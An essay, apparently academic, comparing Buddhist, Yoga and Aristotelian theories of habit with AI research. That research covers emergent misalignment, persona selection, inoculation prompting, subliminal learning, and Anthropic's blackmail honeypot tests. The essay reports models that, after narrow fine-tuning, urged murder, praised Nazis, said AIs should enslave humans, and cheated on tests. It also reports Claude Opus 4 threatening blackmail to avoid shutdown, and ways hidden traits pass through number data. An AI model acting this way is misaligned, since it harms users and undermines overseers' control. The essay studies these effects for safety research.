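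Like the Yoga account, the Buddhist accounts suggest that pretraining leaves many tendencies that a little further training can bring out. Asaṅga gives a reason to look for these tendencies in language. He thought that everyday words and categories leave impressions that shape how people perceive themselves and the world, even when they are not speaking. If the *Cheng Weishi Lun* is right that new seeds can also form, further training should sometimes produce a disposition that pretraining did not supply, but this should take more examples than bringing out an existing one.

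On the Buddhist accounts, training that only stops harmful outputs should change a model's conduct but leave the latent tendency in place. The tendency should become active again when a suitable occasion arises, as Vyāsa would also predict. The Buddhist accounts differ in what they expect to remove the tendency. Correcting the mistaken view behind it should have a more lasting effect than only strengthening the opposite behaviour, even when both give equally good results at first. Researchers would have to identify that view before testing the model. Otherwise, they could explain any relapse afterwards by saying that the training had only suppressed the tendency.

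## Training on insecure code: a narrow practice changes general behaviour

Aristotle's account implies that practising one kind of wrongdoing does not make a learner bad in general, and the Abhidhamma implies that it does. To test this on a model, researchers need a narrow harmful practice that looks nothing like the situations they test afterwards. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) used writing insecure computer code in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

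The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with a program, and the answer is code with a security hole and no comment. For example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets every account on the computer change the copy. The users never mention security.

The researchers then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what a user who has had enough of her husband should do. Another model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones. About 20% of the remaining answers were misaligned, which here means harmful or malicious, compared with none before the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman to kill the husband, praised Nazi ideology and said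 that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues use the term *emergent misalignment* for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task.

The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions and the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of only 6% on a longer list of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, while weaker models almost never did.

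Owain Evans, who supervised the work, suggests a reason in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. To see what is wrong with the training answers, a model has to recognise the security hole and understand that the user did not ask for it and may use the code without knowing about it. Weaker models may miss some of this. Results with other data fit his suggestion. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers produced emergent misalignment in much smaller models using risky financial advice, dangerous sports tips and bad medical advice, which is easier to recognise as harmful than insecure code.

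### What the training data had to contain

Training on the same kind of tasks with secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. The effect also did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class.

Another comparison used "jailbreak" fine-tuning, which trains a model to comply with harmful requests. The resulting models did so, but they did not become malicious when asked harmless questions. The insecure-code models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, even though they usually still refused openly harmful requests. Emergent misalignment therefore involves more than losing the training to refuse. The contrast may be less sharp in practice. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had found some misalignment in models it trained, for internal testing, to help with every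 request.

Training data can make a model misaligned without containing a harmful act. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, and had it continue almost 15,000 number sequences. They deleted the instruction from the data and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the sequences, in which numbers such as 666 and 911 came up often. The copy became misaligned. Fine-tuning on numbers that GPT-4o produced without an instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, had almost no effect.

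The models trained on the "evil numbers", however, showed most of their misalignment only when the researchers worded a question like the training examples. Every insecure-code model also gave more misaligned answers when the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python code, including some models that had given none to the plain questions.

Betley and colleagues also checked whether the effect depends on the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code. The model then answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside a small web program for it to complete. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and a base model trained on secure code did not. The exact rate is uncertain because some answers, such as a line of script that made a web page display "join my cult", count as both insecure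 code and misalignment.

### Selecting a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain the spread in terms of personas, which a model learns in pretraining from text by and about real people and fictional characters. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. Training on such answers should therefore make the Assistant more like that person on every subject.

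The formal version in *The Persona Selection Model* treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is:

$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{character}) \times P(\text{examples} \mid \text{character})$$

To illustrate how this could work with invented numbers, suppose an ethical expert leaves a security hole in 1% of answers, a careless programmer in 30% and a malicious one in 90%.

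| Character | Probability before training | After one insecure answer | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical expert | 98% | 60% | almost 0% |
| Careless programmer | 1.9% | 35% | 7% |
| Malicious programmer | 0.1% | 5% | 93% |

Carelessness explains a single example of insecure code much better than malice does, but it is a much worse explanation for five in a row, because even careless programmers sometimes write secure code.

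A reader commenting on *The Persona Selection Model* objected that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better, so the persona selection model could have explained the result equally well if the fine-tuned models had stayed harmless. A co-author replied that the training answers do not look like ordinary mistakes. The model writes only a few lines in each example, and those lines always contain a security flaw. In one example, a user building a telehealth app asks for the missing lines that read in a patient's insurance details, and the answer uses a function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data.

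The reply works for this case, but the reader was right to ask for predictions made in advance, because slightly different numbers in the table would have favoured carelessness. The probabilities also cannot be taken literally, because 6,000 examples would then make malice practically certain, and GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers about 80% of the time.

### Breadth as a by-product

The rival explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that training changes whichever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights also affect unrelated answers. Nadaf calls this the accumulation account, because on this view the broad change in behaviour is the sum of many small side effects. Ren's formula for how an update on one example changes the response to another describes the same kind of side effect.

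Nadaf tried to separate the two explanations using the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. As the model reads, each layer turns every token into a list of 5,120 numbers, called activations. Nadaf had the model read the same responses twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the speaker as careful. Since the responses were identical, any difference in their activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

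In each of four unrelated domains, including code, these differences lay mostly along a few directions, which together form a *subspace*. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, and about 82% of the overlap lay outside a similar subspace for writing style. So the model already had a common way of representing reckless speakers before anyone fine-tuned it on bad advice.

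Nadaf then removed this subspace, or added it, at different points:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None: ordinary fine-tuning on narrow bad advice | 27.7% | |
| Remove the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% when removing a random subspace |
| Remove it only after fine-tuning, while the model answers | About a third fewer | No reduction with a random subspace |
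| Stop the weights from changing along the subspace | 26.6% | 26.7% without this restriction |
| Add it to the activations of the original model, with no bad fine-tuning | Up to 45.4%, rising with the dose | None when adding a random direction |

The last result is the most impressive because Nadaf fixed the subspace before training any misaligned model, and the original model then became misaligned without any bad examples. The result shows that the subspace can produce misalignment, but not that ordinary fine-tuning produces it that way.

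The fall from 27.7% to zero is much weaker evidence about fine-tuning than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice. Its score for giving that advice fell from 0.90 to zero, so it had no narrow practice that could spread to its general behaviour. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, or perhaps any character at all.

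Nadaf tested whether purpose matters by calculating the first update that fine-tuning would make on insecure code the user had not requested, and the first update on the same code when the user wanted it for teaching. On 69% of 75 sets of unrelated prompts, the update from the unrequested code did more to favour misaligned answers over aligned ones. The persona account predicts this difference, but it was small, at about 7% of the effect that the two updates had in common, and an update on ordinary, harmless chat favoured misaligned answers even more. After 375 steps of training, the difference had not appeared in the model's answers. Of these, 1.8 to 5.2% were misaligned after training on the unrequested code, and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

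The two accounts also disagree about variety. If bad examples are evidence about a character, the same amount of bad data should do more harm when it covers more subjects. Nadaf found this effect with a measure based on the probabilities the model gave to prepared answers. In the model's own answers, misalignment was 26.9% after training on bad data from four domains and averaged 15.4% after training on one, but the difference was not statistically reliable. After training on a harmless mixture of the same size, misalignment was 1.0%.

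Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the misalignment out of the weights afterwards, and all of them failed:

- Nadaf tried to separate the standing tendency from the mere ability to portray a bad author, and to remove only the tendency. The ability suffered more than the tendency did.
- Subtracting the persona component from the weight changes made no useful difference. It accounted for only 0.3% of them.
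- In the third attempt, Nadaf blocked the model from writing along the subspace. The same small dose as before still brought the misalignment back, and about 97% of the subspace had formed again.

This resembles the Yoga and Buddhist distinction between suppressing a tendency and removing it. However, all three edits used the same method to locate the subspace in the weights, and that method turned out to have little to do with where fine-tuning makes its changes, so the edits may have targeted the wrong part of the weights.

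Nadaf concludes that narrow fine-tuning draws on an existing structure in the model that represents authors, in addition to causing a general drift that Nadaf does not explain. This is a fair reading for the one model tested, which has 14 billion weights. The results do not rule out the by-product explanation, since the drift is much larger than the effect of purpose. They also do not show where the structure came from, because the model had already been through assistant training.

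### Persona-model collapse

Emergent misalignment may also involve damage to the model's ability to keep characters distinct. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models from four families play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each character answered 30 moral questions ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

After training on insecure code, the characters became cruder. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 73% of its answers, up from 19% before the training, compared with 48% after training on secure code. The characters also became less consistent, and a measure of how stable their repeated answers were fell by 75% on average across the four model families. It also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning itself. Scores on a general knowledge test did not fall detectably,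 so a general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation.

Costa and Vicente also looked at one model's activations for 1,000 characters. After training on insecure code, the activations varied along fewer directions, most clearly in the last layers. If training had only moved every character the same distance towards villainy, the number of directions would not have changed.

One of their findings fits poorly with the idea that training selects an ordinary villain. When the original models played a toxic character, they rated care and fairness low in importance. Most of the misaligned models, answering as themselves, rated both highly, along with nearly everything else.

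Costa and Vicente accept that a model could both shift towards a darker character and become worse at maintaining any character. Other evidence suggests that a model can acquire a definite bad character without much other damage. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two models on answers that another model had written in an evil character, and compared the results with those of training on merely incorrect advice about the same subjects (health, careers and car maintenance). The evil character's answers produced much more misalignment and left general knowledge almost intact, whereas the incorrect advice lowered knowledge scores and caused almost no misalignment. The comparison is not quite fair, because the evil character's answers already display the trait that the researchers later measured.

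### Why the harm does not stay in the code

A model could in principle learn to write insecure Python code and still behave well in everything else. Evans grants that neural networks can memorise very specific behaviours. But according to Costa and Vicente, work by Soligo and colleagues suggests that training can produce broad misalignment more easily than a failure confined to one area.

Evans gives two reasons why training on insecure code might make a model behave badly in general. He told 80,000 Hours that a character who is sneaky in code and admirable everywhere else is very odd, and that pretraining text would contain hardly any such characters. A generally bad character is more familiar, so the model has less to learn. Evans (2025) also pointed out in *Emergent Misalignment* that nothing in the training examples rewards the model for staying good elsewhere, so general badness fits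 the 6,000 examples just as well as narrow badness. The second reason explains why training allows the bad behaviour to spread, but explaining why it does spread requires the first reason or something like it.

Before publishing, the researchers ran a small survey asking people to predict the result, and the respondents did not expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes them as experts and the result as highly unexpected to them. Evans says he knows of no theory that had predicted it. An account of habituation that implies the result therefore does better than informed opinion did, though with the benefit of hindsight.

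### How the older accounts fare

The similarity baseline predicts that the model will write insecure code on coding tasks and give normal answers to questions about dinner parties and husbands. Most of the answers fit this prediction. The baseline also correctly predicts the effect of format, since misalignment was more common when the questions looked like the training data. But it doesn't explain why a model would recommend a hitman after training on code alone.

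Aristotle's theory explains part of the result better than the baseline does. Someone who plants a security hole betrays a person who relies on him, and so does someone who gives harmful medical advice. If like activities produce like states, practising one could encourage the other, although the subjects are unrelated. Praise for Nazi leaders and a wish for AIs to rule over people are much harder to count as the same vice, so this wider spread counts against his theory.

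A defender could reply that the training damaged practical wisdom, and with it all the virtues. That might explain bad judgment in many areas, but not malice, because a person can lack a virtue without having the opposite vice. An assistant without practical wisdom should give clumsy advice about an unhappy marriage, but it would have no particular reason to suggest murder.

Xunzi thinks general character comes only from long and broad practice, and 6,000 answers of one kind are neither long nor broad practice compared with everything a model reads in pretraining. So his theory would not predict the spread to general behaviour either. His warning that a learner must not be of two minds fits the evidence better. Betley and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who mixed insecure code with harmless examples and found that emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the mix was insecure.

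Accumulation is also visible during training. In the assistant version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the effects of training on secure and insecure code began to diverge after about 40 steps. From then on, the probability of misaligned choices rose steadily with insecure code and levelled off or fell with secure code. But training by small updates usually produces gradual change, so the steady rise is not evidence for Xunzi's theory over the others.

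The Buddhist account fits the main result best. A model that practises deceiving users in code also practises shamelessness, so it should become more willing to harm people elsewhere. The account does not require the model to behave badly every time, and it explains why training on secure code does not have this effect.

The jailbreak comparison is harder for the Buddhist account to explain. Knowingly helping someone do harm should also strengthen shamelessness, yet the jailbroken models did not become malicious in general. The persona selection model can explain this, since a character who does whatever users ask is obedient rather than cruel. Anthropic's experience with models that help with every request gives the Buddhist account some support, but Evans says only that those models showed "some degree" of misalignment.

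The evil numbers are a problem for any account that requires the learner to practise a harmful act or intention. A list of numbers doesn't deceive or hurt anyone, and the training text gives no motive for them. The persona selection model can explain the result, because 666 and 911 are numbers a sinister or provocative character would choose. Marks and colleagues also report that a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38. Old bird names are not rooted in greed, hatred or delusion, so shared moral roots can't be the only reason that narrow training changes behaviour more generally. The closest match among the older ideas is Patañjali's claim that a particular kind of life brings out the tendencies that suit it, if a role can count as a kind of life.

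## The same outputs with a different purpose or source

Aristotle and the Buddhists held that two people can do the same thing and develop different characters as a result. Researchers can test this on models by keeping the training answers the same and changing the request before them. They can also change which model wrote the answers.

### Insecure code for a security class

As described earlier, models did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions when users in the training data wanted the insecure code for a class. The stated reason limited how far the behavior spread, but the models still learned to write insecure code. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that they did so about as often as models trained on the original data.

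A view that counts acts alone predicts no difference between the two versions, because the code is equally insecure in both. The Buddhist account predicts a difference, because an assistant that gives flawed code to someone who asked for it deceives nobody and so does not practise shamelessness. Aristotle's account also suggests a difference, though less firmly. An unjust person chooses the unjust act, whereas this assistant includes the flaw only for the sake of the lesson.

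Some misalignment remained, however. When Tan and colleagues put "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" in the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, and asked about other subjects, the models now gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time. The original model gave none with the same sentence. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 after adding cues from the training prompts. So practice for a harmless purpose had still left some harmful tendency. The Jains, who thought that even unintended harm leaves a small trace, can explain this more easily than the Buddhists.

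### Asking for the unwanted trait

In inoculation prompting, developers ask for an unwanted trait in the training prompts, then leave the request out when they use the model. In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt asked for capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish without the capitals.

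They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another contained answers that cheat on tests, and the third contained only odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with this prompt greatly reduced the misalignment for all three, and the models trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code.

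A prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error also prevented the misalignment. A closely matched prompt saying only that the model writes code did not, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. These results contradict the similarity baseline, which predicts that any unusual prompt would prevent the misalignment by making the training examples less similar to ordinary questions.

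Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues independently tested the same idea in the same month in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They used four sets of answers that each taught both a useful skill and a bad habit.

| Skill | Bad habit in the training answers | What the training prompt added | Effect on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | Returning only the value that the visible test checks | A request for code that passes that test and fails on other inputs | More correct programs and less cheating |
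| Scoring restaurant reviews | Giving higher scores whenever a review mentions ambiance | A statement that such reviews score higher | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with the user's proposed answer | A statement that the user's answer is correct | Less agreement with wrong answers, and usually slightly less skill |
| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Insulting the other person | A request for a very mean reply | Less harassment and slightly more persuasive replies |

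Each comparison is with a model trained on the same answers without the added text. Small changes in wording mattered. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

### A simple model of why it works

Wichers and colleagues explain the effect by how much the model still has to learn. Let $T^*$ be the level of the trait in the training answers, and $T_s$ the level that the model already shows before training when the prompt asks for the trait. The change that training makes on ordinary prompts is then

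$$\text{change} = k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

where $k$ is the share of the learning that carries over when the request is absent. The formula assumes that training brings the model all the way to $T^*$ under the training prompt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 10 out of 100 for flattery and the training answers score 80. Training without a request for flattery raises the model's score by 70 points. If a request already brings the model to 70, only 10 points remain, and with $k = 1$ the model ends at 20 on ordinary prompts. A request that brings it to 90 overshoots the training answers by 10 points, so training lowers its score on ordinary prompts to 0. The toy model of training described earlier shows the same effect. If a prompt raises the probability of the wanted answer from 27% to 90%, the gap that drives the update shrinks from 0.73 to 0.10.

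The formula implies that the prompts which best bring out a trait before training should also inoculate best against it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two effects in four cases. In a fifth, none of the prompts made the base model Qwen 2 cheat on its coding tests before training, yet several of them inoculated it. The formula can explain this only if $k$ varies from prompt to prompt, which would make it much less predictive.

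It does explain one failure well. In a smaller test, asking a model for playful answers during training stopped it from learning playfulness, as intended, but also stopped it from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the request had already brought out some of both traits.

### What the inoculated model keeps

An inoculated model can still show the trait. Tan and colleagues brought broad misalignment back with the prompt "You are evil" and, more surprisingly, with "You write secure code". In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with three datasets: insecure code, answers in the persona of Hitler, and obvious lies. The models seemed safe on standard questions, but harmless prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment, even when they meant the opposite. The effect weakened but did not disappear when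 the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

The similarity baseline explains these triggers better than any of the older accounts. "You write secure code" has the same subject and form as the training data and differs only in meaning. A learner that had connected the bad conduct with a bad purpose should not have responded to this trigger.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists further drawbacks. The method works poorly when no prompt can bring out the trait. It can suppress wanted traits along with unwanted ones, and in reinforcement learning it can lead a model to try more bad strategies. But the paper also cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which using the method to train production models led to a 75–90% reduction in the misalignment that follows from cheating.

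Two methods from 2026 reduce the side effects:

- Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, set aside a small number of examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These made up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training. They gave these examples varied ordinary prompts and inoculated the rest. Across six pairs of traits, the models showed less of the unwanted trait under unrelated prompts and kept more of the wanted one. A direct request still brought the unwanted trait out.
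- Riché and colleagues replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They trained it to produce the unwanted trait, attached it while the model learned its task, and then removed it. The simplest version left no new surprising triggers in three tests, but the models learned less of the wanted trait than with a prompt.

The adapter also worked for an ability that no prompt could bring out. The training answers were written in French and encoded in a cipher that the model could not yet use. With the adapter attached, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training contained no unencoded French words.

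### Whether a purpose in a prompt is an intention

Inoculation shows, as the security class did, that identical outputs can leave different tendencies. But it is a problem for the accounts that put most weight on intention. If we judge by the intention the training text gives the speaker, the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" turns a careless-looking act into a malicious one. The Jains and the Buddhists should therefore expect a stronger and more lasting tendency to do harm, but on ordinary prompts the tendency was weaker.

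A Buddhist could reply that the assistant is only obeying, so the intention it practises is compliance. That may be right, but it changes how the intention is identified after the result is known. A better reply is that the training did strengthen malice, but tied it to the role of a malicious assistant, so it stays inactive outside that role. This can be tested, because inoculated models should then behave worse than ordinarily trained ones when a prompt asks for the trait. Wichers and colleagues made a similar comparison for their milder traits and found this effect in only two of six models.

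Some successful prompts do not state a purpose. The sentence about subtle errors describes a habit without saying what it is for. In the restaurant task, telling the model that reviews mentioning ambiance score higher worked better than instructing it to score them higher. A worked example of cheating was among the best inoculations for code. All of these tell the model what kind of answer to expect, which makes the answer less surprising, as a request does. The formula requires only this reduction in surprise.

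Aristotle has a different difficulty. He says that writing a sentence from dictation does not show that the writer knows grammar, which seems to fit inoculation. But his beginners also act on other people's instructions, and they still become just. If inoculation worked on children, a child whose parents told her every time to share would share only when told. Aristotle expects the habit to outlast the instruction. He could answer that good parents gradually stop giving instructions. Dymkiewicz and colleagues did roughly the same by showing good conduct under prompts that had not asked for it.

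In the class data, the purpose belongs to the user, and a reader has to infer what the assistant intends. In the Abhidhamma, an intention is an event in a conscious mind, and a sentence in a prompt is at most evidence of one. So the experiments refute the view that only the act counts, but they do not show that intention makes the difference. To show that, researchers would have to vary the purpose while keeping the answers equally predictable. In the earlier comparison, the first training updates for requested and unrequested code differed only slightly.

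### A preference hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from outputs that show no visible trace of it. Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical exchange, in which the prompt lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and the teacher continues with 654, 823, 571 and so on. The researchers discard any answer that contains more than numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining answers without the instruction about owls, and the student often comes to prefer owls.

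When Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1, the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. A reader could connect the earlier "evil numbers" with a sinister author, but numbers such as 654 and 823 have no visible connection to owls.

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models that started from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Feng and colleagues have since found weak transfer between different base models. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers within the answers destroys the signal.

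Skills and behaviours can pass from teacher to student in this way, as well as tastes. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on numbers from this teacher answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. In a third experiment, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%.

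### Why the starting model matters

A toy model with two weights shows how this is possible. Suppose that the score for "owl" is $a$ and the score for the number 654 is $a + b$, with both weights starting at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $a$ to 1, which also raises its score for 654 to 1. The student is trained only to match the teacher's score for 654. Gradient descent moves both weights equally, because both contribute equally to the error, so the student ends with $a = b = 0.5$. It now has half of the teacher's preference for owls. In a model where the score for 654 depended on $b$ and a third weight $c$, the same training would not change the preference for owls.

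In practice, the teacher model is usually instructed to love owls, and its weights do not change. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such an instruction works much like adding a fixed direction, or *steering vector*, to the model's activations. Training on the teacher's numbers gave the student nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

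Their account predicts which traits will transfer. Adding the teacher's direction to the original model did not make it name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn to prefer those animals either. The account also explains why the teacher and student need to share a starting model. Different models represent the same concept by different directions, so a direction from one usually does not help predict the numbers that another would write. But a single direction does not fully explain abilities. In the letter-counting experiment, the best steering vector reached only 48.8%.

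Feng and colleagues showed that the effect does not require LoRA, a common method that trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights fixed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had attributed the effect to that method. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student whose weights were all trained named the cat 3% of the time, while one trained with the smallest adapter did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also passed the preference on strongly. Adding new sequences helped far more than repeating old ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of separate lists, so training favours it when a student cannot easily memorise them.

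Nief and colleagues showed that the preference can depend heavily on context. They trained a Qwen model, under a system prompt identifying it as ChatGPT, on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves. The trained model named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, but in 13% with an empty prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. The preference resembles one of Doris's local traits more than a hexis.

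### Does "perfuming" predict it?

Subliminal learning is hard to explain with any theory in which acts shape character through what they mean to the person doing them. Aristotle's rule that states arise from similar activities gives no reason to expect the result, because continuing a list of numbers is not like loving owls. The student has no stated intention concerning owls that could account for it. Confucian learning by example does not explain it either, because an example has to be visible. The similarity baseline also fails if it uses features that an observer could list beforehand.

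Tan and colleagues found that the training prompt "You hate owls" prevented the student model from acquiring a preference for owls, while a prompt about loving birds did not. Mentioning owls seems to matter more for blocking the effect than the attitude expressed towards them.

Most of the Yogācāra theory of perfuming doesn't fit this case, though its image of a cloth that takes on a scent from whatever lies beside it, without resembling it, looks more promising. In the theory, a seed produces something of its own kind, so writing numbers should leave a tendency to write numbers. The *Cheng Weishi Lun* also rules out perfuming by another person's mind or by a past moment, and the teacher wrote its numbers before the student's training began.

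A defender might argue that a teacher and a student copied from one model count as the same person, which would explain why a shared starting model matters. However, nobody would have drawn this from the text without knowing the result, and it still does not account for the gap in time. A strict reading of perfuming therefore predicts that the preference will not pass to the student. The looser idea that things pick up something from whatever they have been near fits the owl result, but it would fit almost any other result as well, and it does not explain why shuffling the numbers should remove the effect.

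Śrīdhara's account of traces comes closer. In it, a listener understands a word from sounds that are meaningless separately, much as a student model acquires a preference for owls from thousands of lists of numbers, none of which contains that preference. But the listener already knows the word that the sounds make up, and nothing in Śrīdhara's account suggests that lists of numbers could produce such a preference.

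## Training on reasons compared with training on conduct

Researchers at Anthropic kept the right decision in the training answers and changed how fully the answers explained it. This approach is closer to moral education than inoculation prompting is.

The tests they used are called honeypots because each offers a model an unethical way to reach a goal. In the best known, a model reading a company's email learns that a fictional employee who is about to shut the model down is having an affair. The researchers watch whether the model threatens to expose him. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 made this threat in up to 96% of trials.

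They think this behaviour came from pretraining and that later training had failed to remove it. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without software tools. When a model was given tools and a dramatic story, it fell back on what it had learned to expect of AIs, probably from science fiction. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

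### Ten thousand right decisions

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy of training on dilemmas built like the honeypots used in the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of these dilemmas, sampled answers to them, and kept about 10,000 in which the assistant did not misbehave. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these answers lowered its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Choosing the answers with Anthropic's own reward model worked even less well.

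They then had the model write its answers with added instructions, which they deleted before training. The best set of instructions described an assistant that admits uncertainty, opposes deception, and argues against unjust rules but leaves the final decision to humans. The decisions in the new answers were the same, but the explanations were longer. Training on these answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

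The comparison is between training on a little ethical reasoning and training on a lot. Many of the original answers ignored the chance to misbehave, but some gave reasons for not taking it. In one, an assistant that inspects fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because sabotage would compromise its integrity and could create unpredictable risks.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

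In the most efficient training data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The user has a reasonable goal that he could reach by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks what share of the network its automatic defences may affect without human approval. The limit was set at 10% after an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers have begun to exploit the delay while the system waits for approval. The assistant declines to name a new figure. It asks what caused the earlier failure, and suggests that automatic systems could take easily reversible steps while people approve anything that might seriously disrupt the supply.

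Kutasov and colleagues made these data in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, into small sections.
2. For these sections, Claude generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the message and improved it, for instance by removing background that a real user would not give.
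5. Claude answered under an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

They also left out single steps to see which ones mattered. The figures below are all for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
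| Right decisions in near-identical dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with fuller ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without step 4 | | 2% |
| Advice, without step 6 | | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice therefore worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of practice on near-copies of the test. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. Anthropic had already seen the weakness of training on near-copies in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. That model was trained on near-identical dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

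These results are hard to explain with the similarity baseline. The 10,000 dilemmas resemble the honeypots in subject, format and act much more closely than a conversation about a power grid does, so on that baseline the dilemmas should have had the larger effect.

### The constitution as a text to learn

If ethical reasoning in conversations helped, a fuller account of the intended character might help more. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) give such an account in *Claude's Constitution*, which they wrote mainly for Claude. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and they explain the rules they do want Claude to follow. They want Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out the rules itself.

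Askell and colleagues prefer judgment to unexplained constraints partly because they expect judgment, together with a few well-understood rules, to carry over better to new situations. They worry that if Claude learned always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when that does not serve the person, it would come to see itself as the kind of entity that protects itself first. They do not rely on reasons for everything, since they want Claude to keep to a few absolute prohibitions even if an argument has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise.

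Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, calls this approach Aristotelian to its core because it aims at practical wisdom, but he says that "no one knows" how to train it.

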